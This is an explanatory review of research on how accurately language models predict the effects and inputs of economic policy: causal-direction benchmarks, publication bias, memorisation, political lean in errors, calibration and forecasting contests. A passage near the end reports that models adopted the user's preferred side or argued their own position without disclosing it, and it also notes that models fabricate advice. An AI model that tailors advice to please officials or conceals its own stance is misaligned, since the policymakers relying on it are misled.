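| Model | Economics, no example | Related study with a different result | Related study with a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
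| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.9% | 13.7% | 28.9% |
| Average of 19 models | 69.0% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3 8B did about as well as GPT-5.2 without an example but got only 13.7% right when the example was a related study with a different result. A test without examples would not have revealed this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly affected by either kind of example, although its 80.6% accuracy, based on only 124 pairs, has a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 88%.

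In 49% of cases, a model gave different answers depending on which false result it saw. Some of those changes could be noise, so Lee and colleagues compared how often the models' answers matched the false result (32%) with how often they would match by coincidence (17%). The open-weight models followed the false results more than the proprietary ones did.

A correct answer can come with a misleading explanation. In the government-spending example, the related study found that spending raises output, but GPT-5.2 was given a version saying that it lowers output. GPT-5.2 still answered "positive" for the new study, but it attributed the false finding to the monetary and fiscal regime the related study had examined. An official who had copied a result incorrectly would have received a plausible explanation for the wrong result instead of a warning that it might be wrong.

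Raising the limit on description length from 100 to 300 words for both studies increased average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Journals prefer significant results

The benchmark treats published findings as true, but journals don't publish a representative sample of findings. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) found that researchers judged studies with null results to be less publishable, less important and of lower quality than studies with large, significant results, even when sample size and precision were the same. Journal editors and PhD students showed a similar bias.

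In EconCausal's first version, only 670 of the 9,400 questions about direction had a null answer, or about 7%. By contrast, 60% of the survey-experiment comparisons that Shao and colleagues examined were not statistically significant. A low share of nulls raises a model's overall score, because it removes the questions the model would get wrong. Suppose that 40% of an agency's proposals would have positive effects, 20% negative effects and 40% none. With the success rates for economics in the first table, the average model's accuracy would be:

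0.4 × 80.3% + 0.2 × 66.2% + 0.4 × 18.1% ≈ 53%

That is 16 points below its 69% on the benchmark.

Some of the published effects may also be wrong. Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024) analysed 22,281 estimates from 31 leading economics journals and concluded that 56% of the statistically significant results had been subject to some selection for significance, for example because researchers or journals favoured analyses that produced them. At the top five journals, which supply EconCausal's economics papers, the share was 66%. A model that has learned from the same literature gets credit for repeating an exaggerated finding, while a model that correctly predicted no effect would lose a point. The scores therefore also overstate how well models predict real effects.

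The definition of a null result can instead make a model look less accurate than it is, because whether a study finds a significant effect depends partly on how many people it includes. Suppose a programme truly raises an outcome by 0.10 SD. With 100 people in each of two groups, the standard error is about 0.14 SD, so the study will probably report a null. With 2,000 in each group, it is about 0.03 SD, so the study will probably report a positive effect. A model that answers "positive" both times is right about the programme but gets one question wrong. Askarov and colleagues put the median statistical power in their sample at only 7%, meaning that a typical study had a 7% chance of detecting the effect it was looking for. With power that low, luck largely determines which studies of real effects report a null, and no forecaster could score well on them.

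The 19.2% figure therefore overstates how often models mistake a useless policy for a useful one. Scoring the models only on studies large enough to rule out a worthwhile effect, such as the study of school phone bans, would be more informative.

### Recall and labels made by models

Most of the papers appeared before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so leakage may have raised the scores. Lee and colleagues tested for leakage by asking the models to identify the papers behind 68 of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one correct author for 77.9% of them, compared with 26.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.4% for GPT-5.2.

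The researchers found no reliable link between naming a paper and answering its question correctly. Models did no better on heavily cited papers, and their accuracy on papers from 2025 was 73%, no lower than on older ones. These checks offer some reassurance that the models weren't just remembering the findings, but 68 questions are too few to reveal a modest link, and a model can remember a finding without remembering who published it.

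Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out in naming papers, and they were also the most accurate when the related study had a different result. This does not prove that they relied on memory, since more capable models might well be better at both tasks. But because Gemini 3.1 Pro knew the papers so well, its 80.6% is weaker evidence that it can adapt old findings to a new setting.

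Language models also helped build the benchmark. GPT-5 mini read each paper and extracted the treatment, the outcome and the direction of the effect. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models then scored each extraction on six criteria, such as whether the direction matched the paper's main estimate, and the researchers discarded 27.3% of the candidates. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were also among the models tested.

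Mistakes in the labels would usually lower scores, since a model that predicted the real finding would be marked wrong. The screening could raise scores if the three models were more likely to reject surprising findings, leaving the more predictable ones. A tested model might also score higher if it misread papers in the same way as a model that made the labels, but the scores show little sign of this. GPT-5 mini ranked in the middle, and Gemini 3 Flash only matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the screening.

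For an earlier version, three economics professors assessed 206 of the extracted findings, each within their own field, using the same criteria as the models. They agreed with the models on whether to keep a finding 73.8% of the time. Disagreement over about a quarter of the findings makes small differences between models unreliable, but it doesn't explain the gap between 80% on positive effects and 18% on null ones.

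Politics could affect the predictions too, since people on the left and right expect different results from policies such as a minimum-wage increase. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) extends EconCausal to test models on politically contested questions.

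## Political lean in economic predictions

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* tests whether models' wrong answers favour one side when market-oriented and intervention-oriented views disagree. For example, the market-oriented view is that a higher minimum wage reduces hiring by making workers more expensive, while the intervention-oriented view is that it can sustain employment because workers have more to spend or find jobs that suit them better.

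### Finding the contested questions

Lee and colleagues started from EconCausal's 10,490 treatment-outcome pairs. They asked four models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which direction of effect each of two political views would predict. The instructions warned that the two views agree on most pairs. For example, both expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, but they disagree about how the corporate tax rate affects business investment.

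The researchers treated a pair as contested if at least three of the four models gave the two views different answers and the majority answers also differed. That left 1,056 pairs, about a tenth of the total. The published result matched one of the views in 878 of them, the intervention side in 507 and the market side in 371. The other 178 matched neither, for example when one view implied a rise, the other implied a fall and the study found no effect.

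Models may misunderstand one of the views they describe. Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels, and one agreed with 94% and the other with 98%, so gross errors are unlikely. But the labelling models were also given each paper's title, which can reveal the finding and might have made them attribute it to one side more readily than to the other.

### Accuracy and the direction of errors

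Lee and colleagues used two measures:

Accuracy gap = accuracy on pro-intervention results − accuracy on pro-market results

Error direction = (errors towards intervention − errors towards markets) / all errors

If 50 of a model's 100 errors favour intervention, 40 favour markets and 10 favour neither, its error direction is +10%. The table shows some of the 20 models and the averages for closed models, which only their developers can run, and for open-weight models.

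| Model | Right on pro-intervention results | Right on pro-market results | Accuracy gap (points) | Error direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.0% | 50.7% | +9.3 | +0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
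| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3% |

The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models, all except Gemini 3 Flash and the two larger Claude models. With 507 questions on one side and 371 on the other, a single model's gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain all three reversals.

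The lean was strongest in social policy. In an earlier version of the paper, which had 751 questions with a matching side, the average gap was 20.9 points in health care, 18.0 in welfare and redistribution, and −1.0 in taxation. Trade also showed a pro-intervention gap, but the data contain too few contested trade questions (38) to estimate its size.

Contested questions looked harder, with closed models getting 60.8% of the 1,056 right, compared with 74.5% of the uncontested ones. Much of that gap has little to do with politics, because the averages imply that closed models got only about 21% right when the result matched neither view. They got about 69% right on the other 878 contested questions.

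The most recent models tended to have smaller gaps than older ones. In tests of stated opinions, however, *POW* (2025) found that newer models from most providers take more left-wing positions by default than earlier ones. A model's answers to a political quiz therefore don't reliably predict the direction of its forecasting errors.

### Following the base rate

Of the 878 published results, 507 (57.7%) are pro-intervention. A model that guessed using only this base rate, picking the intervention side 57.7% of the time, would be right on 57.7% of the pro-intervention results and 42.3% of the pro-market ones. Its accuracy gap of about 15 points would be larger than the average for either group of models, even though it had no political preference.

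Real models know some of the answers. If a model knows a share k of them and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side with probability q, its gap is:

Gap = (1 − k) × (2q − 1)

With q = 0.577, an overall accuracy of 69% implies that k is about 0.36 and the gap is about 10 points. The closed models' actual gap was 8.5 points. The open models' accuracy of about 60% implies a gap of about 13 points, and their actual gap was 14.2. This calculation is rough because it ignores "null" and "mixed" answers, but it shows that base-rate following could produce most of the accuracy gap.

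The error direction is a better test of a lean. A model that knows only the base rate makes about 214 errors towards intervention (57.7% of the 371 market-side results) and about 214 towards markets (42.3% of the 507 intervention-side results), so its error direction is zero. The closed models' average is close to zero, at +2.3%. In the earlier version of the paper, the 20 models put an average of 59.2% of their predictions on the intervention side, close to the 58.1% of actual results on that side. But Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, at +16.9% and +12.5%, made many more errors towards intervention than they would have by following the base rate.

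An extra lean can come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lee and colleagues tested two Qwen models before and after this training. Before it, Qwen 3 8B had an accuracy gap of 9.9 points but an error direction of only +1.9%, about what base-rate following would give. Afterwards, the gap was 20.3 points and the error direction was +16.9%. For Qwen 3 14B, the error direction went from −2.0% to +9.6%.

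A model can also show a gap because it tends to answer "positive". Llama 3.2 1B gave that answer to nearly every question in EconCausal and had a gap of 9.3 points, larger than the closed models' average, probably because pro-intervention results in this set are more often positive effects. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for the direction of the true effect, their estimate of the pro-intervention advantage fell by 10.7%, so this tendency explains only a small part of the overall pattern.

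Following the base rate is sensible if published results are a fair sample of what policies do, but they may not be, because researchers' politics may affect their estimates. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) inferred economists' politics from the wording of their articles and compared it with their estimates of how strongly taxable income responds to tax rates. The optimal top tax rate implied by these estimates falls from 84% for the most left-wing author to 58% for the most right-wing. Borjas and Breznau reported a similar pattern among research teams in a shared experiment in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, but a 2026 rebuttal, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, argues that their study was faulty. If the literature does lean, a model that follows it will too, and its predictions will be scored as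 accurate on EconCausal.

### What matching rules out

Pro-market results might be harder to predict. To check, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then paired pro-market and pro-intervention questions with the same topic and rating. In the earlier version of the paper, matching 287 questions per side reduced the average gap only from 11.5 to 10.6 points. The current version matches 352 per side and includes a regression on all 878 questions. After adjusting for the model, the topic, the rated difficulty and the direction of the true effect, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.5 times as high for pro-intervention results as for pro-market ones.

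Matching makes it less likely that topic or obvious difficulty explains the gap, but it cannot rule out base-rate following, because accuracy on each side does not depend on how many questions that side has. The model that guesses "intervention" 57.7% of the time would have the same 15-point gap on a balanced sample.

The difficulty ratings are also imperfect because GPT-5 mini was given the true answers, and a question can look easier once the answer is known. The model itself had a pro-intervention gap of 9.7 points. If it rated pro-market results as harder because they ran against its own lean, the matching would have removed part of the lean it was meant to isolate.

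Rewording the question made little difference. Across six versions of the prompt, including two that changed which view came first, the gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 points for open models.

Showing models an example finding from a related paper before asking the question had mixed effects. When the true answer favoured intervention, closed models did 4.0 points better after a pro-intervention example than after a pro-market one. When it favoured markets, the type of example barely changed their average. Individual models reacted very differently: on questions where the true answer favoured markets, Qwen 3 14B did 18.3 points better after a pro-market example than after a pro-intervention one, while Claude Opus 4.6 did 11.2 points worse.

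With any type of example, the average gap was no more than 3 points in either direction. Most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the pro-intervention questions. The questions with examples were also a smaller, different set, which may explain the reduction.

### Evidence of a market lean

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists on 885 questions, most of them about policy. For 13 of the models, the short written justifications resembled the views of market-oriented economists more than those of interventionist ones, but the models' votes leaned this way much less. The measure of justifications also depends on samples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 15 models, so this is weaker evidence than errors found by comparing predictions with measured results.

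The models differed most from the economists on health, education and welfare, where the models chose "agree" 72.4% of the time and the economists 40.4%. Lee and colleagues found their largest pro-intervention gaps in similar fields. But agreeing with a statement is not always the pro-intervention answer. Part of the difference is also only in how strongly each group expressed agreement, because the models almost never chose "strongly agree", while the economists chose it 13.1% of the time across all fields.

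### Priorities and forecasts of quantities

A model needs political priorities to recommend a policy or divide a budget, though not to supply a treatment effect. The few tests of these priorities show that models' priorities differ from those of governments.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model produced six budgets of $390 billion for Spain and six of $1.2 trillion for Germany, for a total of 48 across the four models.

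| Area | Average model share | Approximate actual share in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% (Spain), 14.1% (Germany) | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% |

In the Spanish case, giving pensions 15.3% instead of 40% would cut them by about $96 billion a year. The models also differed widely, with Claude giving Spanish pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o giving them 7.9%.

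Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the pattern is not simply left against right, since one might expect a left-leaning model to spend more on pensions. They suggest that the models favour subjects that are prominent in public debate, such as housing. The prompt may also have steered the models towards such subjects, because it described Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment. It also required them to fund other areas, including education, the environment and justice. The actual shares cover only pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, which together account for more than 90% of the total, so some cut to pensions was unavoidable. A budget that differs from current spending is not a forecasting error, and some people would prefer it, but an official might take it as a neutral starting point.

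Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured GPT-4o mini's priorities by asking it to play a minister and score policies from 0 to 100. Each policy description forecast seven outcomes, and Chupilkin set each outcome to a high or low value. High unemployment lowered the score by 15.9 points, environmental harm by 14.5 and greater inequality by 14.3. High inflation lowered it by 7.1, and high growth raised it by only 2.9. Chupilkin describes this as left of centre. However, the effects are hard to compare, because "high" inflation meant 5% instead of 2%, while the extra environmental harm was not quantified. The finding on unemployment is more robust, because unemployment had the largest effect in all five models that Chupilkin tested on a fiscal stimulus, although those models are now old.

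In allocation games, where a player divides money with someone else, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models' choices favour equal splits and show more aversion to inequality than people's typically do in experiments. These preferences were also easy to shift, for example by changing how the prompt framed the game.

An early test of politically loaded forecasts dates from 2024. Ghenis (2024), in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, asked models to write a scene set in January 2026 in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the data for 2025. In one version Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, and in the other Donald Trump had. Each scene ended with a number, and Ghenis ran 500 trials for each model and outcome. These are the advantages that the models predicted under Harris:

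| Outcome in 2025 | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Higher GDP per person (2017 dollars) | $388 | $802 |
| Lower poverty rate | 1.76 points | 3.42 points |
| Less fine-particle pollution (µg/m³) | 1.26 | 1.51 |

GPT-4o mini's differences were in the same direction as GPT-4o's, while Claude and Gemini refused to answer. Nobody can check the Harris forecasts, because Harris lost. The agreement between the two GPT models doesn't show which candidate's policies were better, since the models may share a political lean. The gaps are also suspiciously large, because a president who takes office in January has little time to change that year's poverty rate by 3.42 points. A realistic uncertainty range around each difference would probably have included zero.

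### Advice that follows the user or the model

Models released in 2026 differ widely in how much their own positions affect their advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. They then asked the models for help with the same questions, saying which side the user leaned towards. On the policy questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly adopted the user's side. Grok 4.6 moved towards the side it had chosen. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

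Models that reply neutrally can answer very differently when forced to choose. Muse then took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, and Sonnet 5 on 4%. Across all the topics, 85% of the replies that argued against the user's side in a hypothetical case did not disclose that the model had a position. If an official tells a model that the minister wants a rule, GPT-5.6 Terra could therefore give support that reflects the minister's wishes, and Grok 4.6 could give its own position without disclosing it. These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether forecasts of measurable effects shift in the same way.

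Fabrication may also be a greater risk than a stable ideological lean. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reached this conclusion after testing six models on advice about Romanian legislation, and found that fabrication depended on how well the training data covered a subject.

### What a one-sided error does to net benefits

Agencies often overestimate both the benefits and the costs of their rules, and those errors partly cancel. A model with a pro-intervention lean would instead tend to overstate a rule's benefits and understate its side effects, such as lost jobs, so both errors would make the rule look better. Together they could make a rule with $22 million in annual benefits and $24 million in annual costs appear worthwhile.

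| Estimate | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit of the rule | Net benefit of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | $22.0m | $24.0m | −$2.0m | +$2.0m |
| Benefits and costs both 10% too high | $24.2m | $26.4m | −$2.2m | +$2.2m |
| Benefits 10% too high, costs 10% too low | $24.2m | $21.6m | +$2.6m | −$2.6m |

If a model overestimates or underestimates both benefits and costs by the same percentage, it still correctly identifies whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. If it overestimates benefits and underestimates costs, an agency could adopt a rule that loses money and later keep it because of the same estimate. A model with a pro-market lean would make the opposite errors. If a rule's true benefits were $26 million and its costs $24 million, underestimating the benefits by 10% and overestimating the costs by 10% would turn a gain of $2 million into an apparent loss of $3 million.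 The agency would then reject the rule, or repeal it if it were already in force. The lean therefore matters as much for the American policy of naming ten rules for repeal with each new one as it does for the new rules. Repeal also saves less than the table suggests, because firms cannot recover money they have already spent on equipment.

These errors also add up across decisions. The pro-intervention estimate in the table is $4.6 million too high. Over fifty such rules, errors of that size in the same direction total $230 million a year. If the errors were equally large but random in direction, the total would typically be off by about $33 million.

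The 10% errors are illustrative, because Lee and colleagues tested only the direction of effects. Their accuracy figures still give a sense of how often a lean could change a conclusion. Suppose that half of 100 contested rules turn out as the intervention view predicts and half as the market view does. At their average accuracy, the closed models would get about 18 of the pro-market results wrong and about 14 of the pro-intervention ones. Qwen 3 8B would get 22 and 12 wrong, respectively.

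Qwen 3 8B got about 67% of the 878 questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%, but Qwen's errors leaned towards intervention and Opus's towards markets. A single accuracy score would not show this difference, so an agency would have to score a model separately on each side to see which way its errors lean.

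## Economic quantities: recall, estimation and forecasting

Besides the treatment effect, analysts doing a cost-benefit analysis need wages, price indices, disease rates and forecasts of how these will change. They could ask a model to recall a published figure, estimate an unpublished one, or forecast a future one. Models' accuracy differs greatly between these tasks, so a good score on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

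### Recalling published figures

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested what GPT-4o remembers about the US economy. They gave it only the name of an indicator and a date, and compared its answers with the published figures. They separately scored its answers for dates before and after its October 2023 cutoff.

| Indicator | Average error, January 1990 to September 2023 (points) | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 (points) |
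|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o remembered recent and often-quoted numbers best. Its figures for monthly job growth were off by an average of 66% over the whole period before the cutoff, but were almost exactly right for the last nine years. Its average error was 0.4% for Meta's share price, tested from 2012, and 36% for Apple's, tested from 1990. The tests did not cover elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another, such as demand to price. Most elasticities appear only in specialist articles, so GPT-4o probably remembers them less well than the unemployment rate.

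*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), found that Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, recalled GDP growth less accurately than unemployment and inflation. The researchers asked it for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers to each question. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for industrial production growth. Its answers followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings.

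Claude also mixed up versions of the same statistic. Statistical agencies publish a first figure for GDP growth and later revise it, sometimes several times. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, Claude's answers behaved like a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first. When they asked for the first figure, the weights were 66% on the first and 34% on the revised. An analyst who relies on a model's memory may therefore get a blend that no agency published.

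Errors roughly doubled over the year before Claude's cutoff, perhaps because less had been written about those months. The prompt required an answer, and Claude kept giving figures for dates as late as 2027, which followed a smooth trend. An analyst converting an old study's costs into today's dollars needs the most recent figures, which a model recalls least accurately. Official statistics are free and quick to look up, so analysts have little reason to rely on a model's memory.

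### Why past data make a model look like a good forecaster

Crane and colleagues also asked Claude to act as a forecaster at various past dates and predict the next quarter using only what people knew then. For 1995 to 2019, its errors were similar to those of the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, and often somewhat smaller. But Claude was only modestly less accurate than when the prompt let it use everything it knew. Not knowing the outcome should reduce accuracy much more than that, so Claude was probably still drawing on what it remembered.

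For more direct evidence, the researchers checked whether Claude's errors about one quarter's GDP were related to surprises in the next quarter, which nobody could have known about at the time. They found a link in some versions of the analysis but not others, and they call the evidence preliminary.

In a clearer test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would be above 2.5%. The instruction made no difference to its accuracy, which was 97.6% for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters between then and its real cutoff. For the few quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

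They also prove that no such instruction can establish whether a model is forecasting or remembering. If a model has seen the outcome, a correct "forecast" could come from skill or memory. A wrong one is no more informative, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who didn't know the answer. Training a model to forget has the same problem, since researchers who see only its answers cannot tell whether it has lost the information or learned to withhold it.

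Removing names and dates often fails too. In one test, GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from the opening remarks of an earnings call, even though the company, places, dates and numbers were blanked out.

Another common defence is to add a short test on data from after the model's training cutoff, but short tests are too noisy. With 17 months of data, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 12 points, so a forecaster whose true accuracy is 70% would be hard to distinguish from one who guesses at random.

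A small forecast error can be unimpressive, even for dates after a model's training cutoff. Given the previous two days' closing values of the S&P 500 share index, GPT-4o had an average error of only 0.64% for days after its cutoff, nearly as low as the 0.50% for earlier days. But it predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 81% before the cutoff. Share indices usually move little in a day, so repeating yesterday's value also gives a small error. Unemployment and inflation change slowly too, so an agency should compare a model's forecasts with the simple forecast that nothing will change.

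Testing a model on figures from after its knowledge ended also requires knowing when it ended, and that date can be uncertain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) sets out a way to find it, using 2,226 macroeconomic figures, share prices and policy outcomes. For each numerical fact, a model chooses among four values about one typical monthly change apart. The researchers then compare the date when its knowledge runs out with the developer's published cutoff and the cutoff the model gives. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids the problem by collecting models' estimates of economic indicators before their official release.

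### Estimating figures that nobody has published

Many inputs to a cost-benefit analysis have never been published, such as the average pay of night-shift inspectors in one industry. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) creates test questions of this kind by choosing random subgroups from three datasets and calculating an average for each. One question asks for the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Anyone with the data can calculate the answer, but it is unlikely to appear in a model's training text.

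The test has 178 statistics. The models had to give a full probability distribution for each one, including a central estimate and a measure of how uncertain it was. To put the errors in perspective, the researchers compared them with estimates from a few real cases drawn at random from the same subgroup. These are the results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Dataset | Model closer than 5 real cases | Model closer than 30 real cases | Model plus 30 cases closer than 30 cases alone |
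|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 37.0% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| Health survey | 74.3% | 37.8% | 50.4% |

Renda and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate is about as informative as five real cases. An agency that can telephone thirty firms should usually do that rather than rely on a model alone. The last column suggests that it could also combine the model's estimate with the real cases, which usually helped and did no harm on the health data.

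The benefit of combining them depends on how honest the model's uncertainty is. Suppose the model's estimate is m with standard deviation s, and the average of the real cases is x with standard error e. If both follow normal distributions, the combined estimate is:

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose an agency wants to know how many hours a year a firm spends keeping a type of record. A model's estimate is 100 hours with a standard deviation of 20, and five firms report an average of 140 hours with a standard error of 20. The two get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 120 hours. If the model gives a standard deviation of 10 instead, its estimate gets four times the weight of the firms' answers, and the result is 108 hours. An overconfident model therefore pulls the combined estimate away from what the firms reported.

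Models are usually overconfident on such questions. On the company finance questions in *OpenEstimate*, even the best models' ranges had to extend three of the model's stated standard deviations either side of the estimate to capture 80% of the true values. With a well-calibrated normal distribution, 1.3 would be enough. On the health questions, models' errors tended to be larger when they stated more uncertainty, but this did not hold reliably on the other two datasets.

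Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much worse calibration in newer models. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, and requested a 95% range for each answer. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Larger models were also more accurate, with a median error of about 23% for Opus and 90% for Haiku.

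The wording of the questions may explain part of this. At least some asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually means the margin of error from sampling. That margin is narrow for groups of 500 or more people, so a model that supplied it would look overconfident even if it was unsure of the figure itself. However, models were also overconfident in other tests. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average, and suggests that models neglect extreme values that they themselves consider possible. In *CausalDS* (2026), where models estimated treatment effects by analysing data, every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, usually because the estimate was reasonable but the range around it was too narrow.

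Vivalt's trial forecasts, except those from GPT-5.1, were far better calibrated than Hobor's estimates. Vivalt's models were mostly newer than Hobor's, and the study plans gave them much more information. The two tests have no models in common, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. An agency can't assume that a model with well-calibrated trial forecasts will also give well-calibrated ranges for wages or disease rates.

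When Hobor and colleagues had models reason more before answering, the ranges became wider, but neither accuracy nor coverage consistently improved. Recalibrating the ranges against questions with known answers brought coverage close to 95%. In a small preliminary experiment, web search made the answers worse overall. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, though that drop could have been due to chance.

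The models also tended to underestimate how common health conditions were. Their median estimate for conditions in the American health survey was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. An agency that used such estimates to count the people a health rule would help could miss more than half of the benefit.

Models may hold better information than their written answers show. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that estimates of regional and company statistics were better when based on models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes before it produces text, than when models wrote the estimates themselves. An agency could use this method only with a model whose hidden states it can access, such as an open-weight one.

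### Forecasting future values

Forecasting contests avoid leakage because the outcomes don't exist yet when the forecasters answer. In ForecastBench, one of the largest, forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events. It draws its "dataset" questions from series such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions from platforms where people bet on or forecast events. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past contests.

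By July 2026 the best systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the top system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. In a preliminary ranking on dataset questions, 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters.

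These systems do much more than answer a single prompt. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. An official who types a question into a chatbot shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

The human forecasts in the comparison are out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity for this reason. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

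A Metaculus forecasting contest between bots and current human forecasters gives a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so an agency would need to know which bots to trust.

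Some of the skill forecasters show on ForecastBench's market questions may come from the markets, because, as the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) points out, they see the current market price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Forecasters seldom have a market price to start from when they assess a proposed regulation.

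Contest questions also differ from those a cost-benefit analyst has to answer. Many ask for the probability of an event rather than an amount, and the institute was still planning to add questions that ask for a range of values. Contest questions tend to resolve within months, while a rule's costs and benefits can run for decades. Forecasting skill should still be useful for inputs that a rule hardly affects, such as next year's fuel price or wage growth.

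### The alternative that nobody observes

A forecast of the unemployment rate can be scored against the published figure, but a forecast of a policy's effect can't be scored this way because the policy and its alternative never both happen. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on published figures and still be wrong about the effects of policies.

Suppose two forecasters consider the safety rule from the first section, which costs $24 million a year and yields $13 million in benefits for each death it prevents.

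| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the rule | 10 | 8 |
| Expected deaths with the rule | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Deaths avoided | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Net benefit | +$8.5 million | −$17.5 million |

If the agency adopts the rule, both forecasters get the same score, because they disagree only about how many workers would have died without it, which nobody will observe. If the agency rejects the rule, the number of deaths will show which forecaster's baseline was closer, but not what effect the rule would have had.

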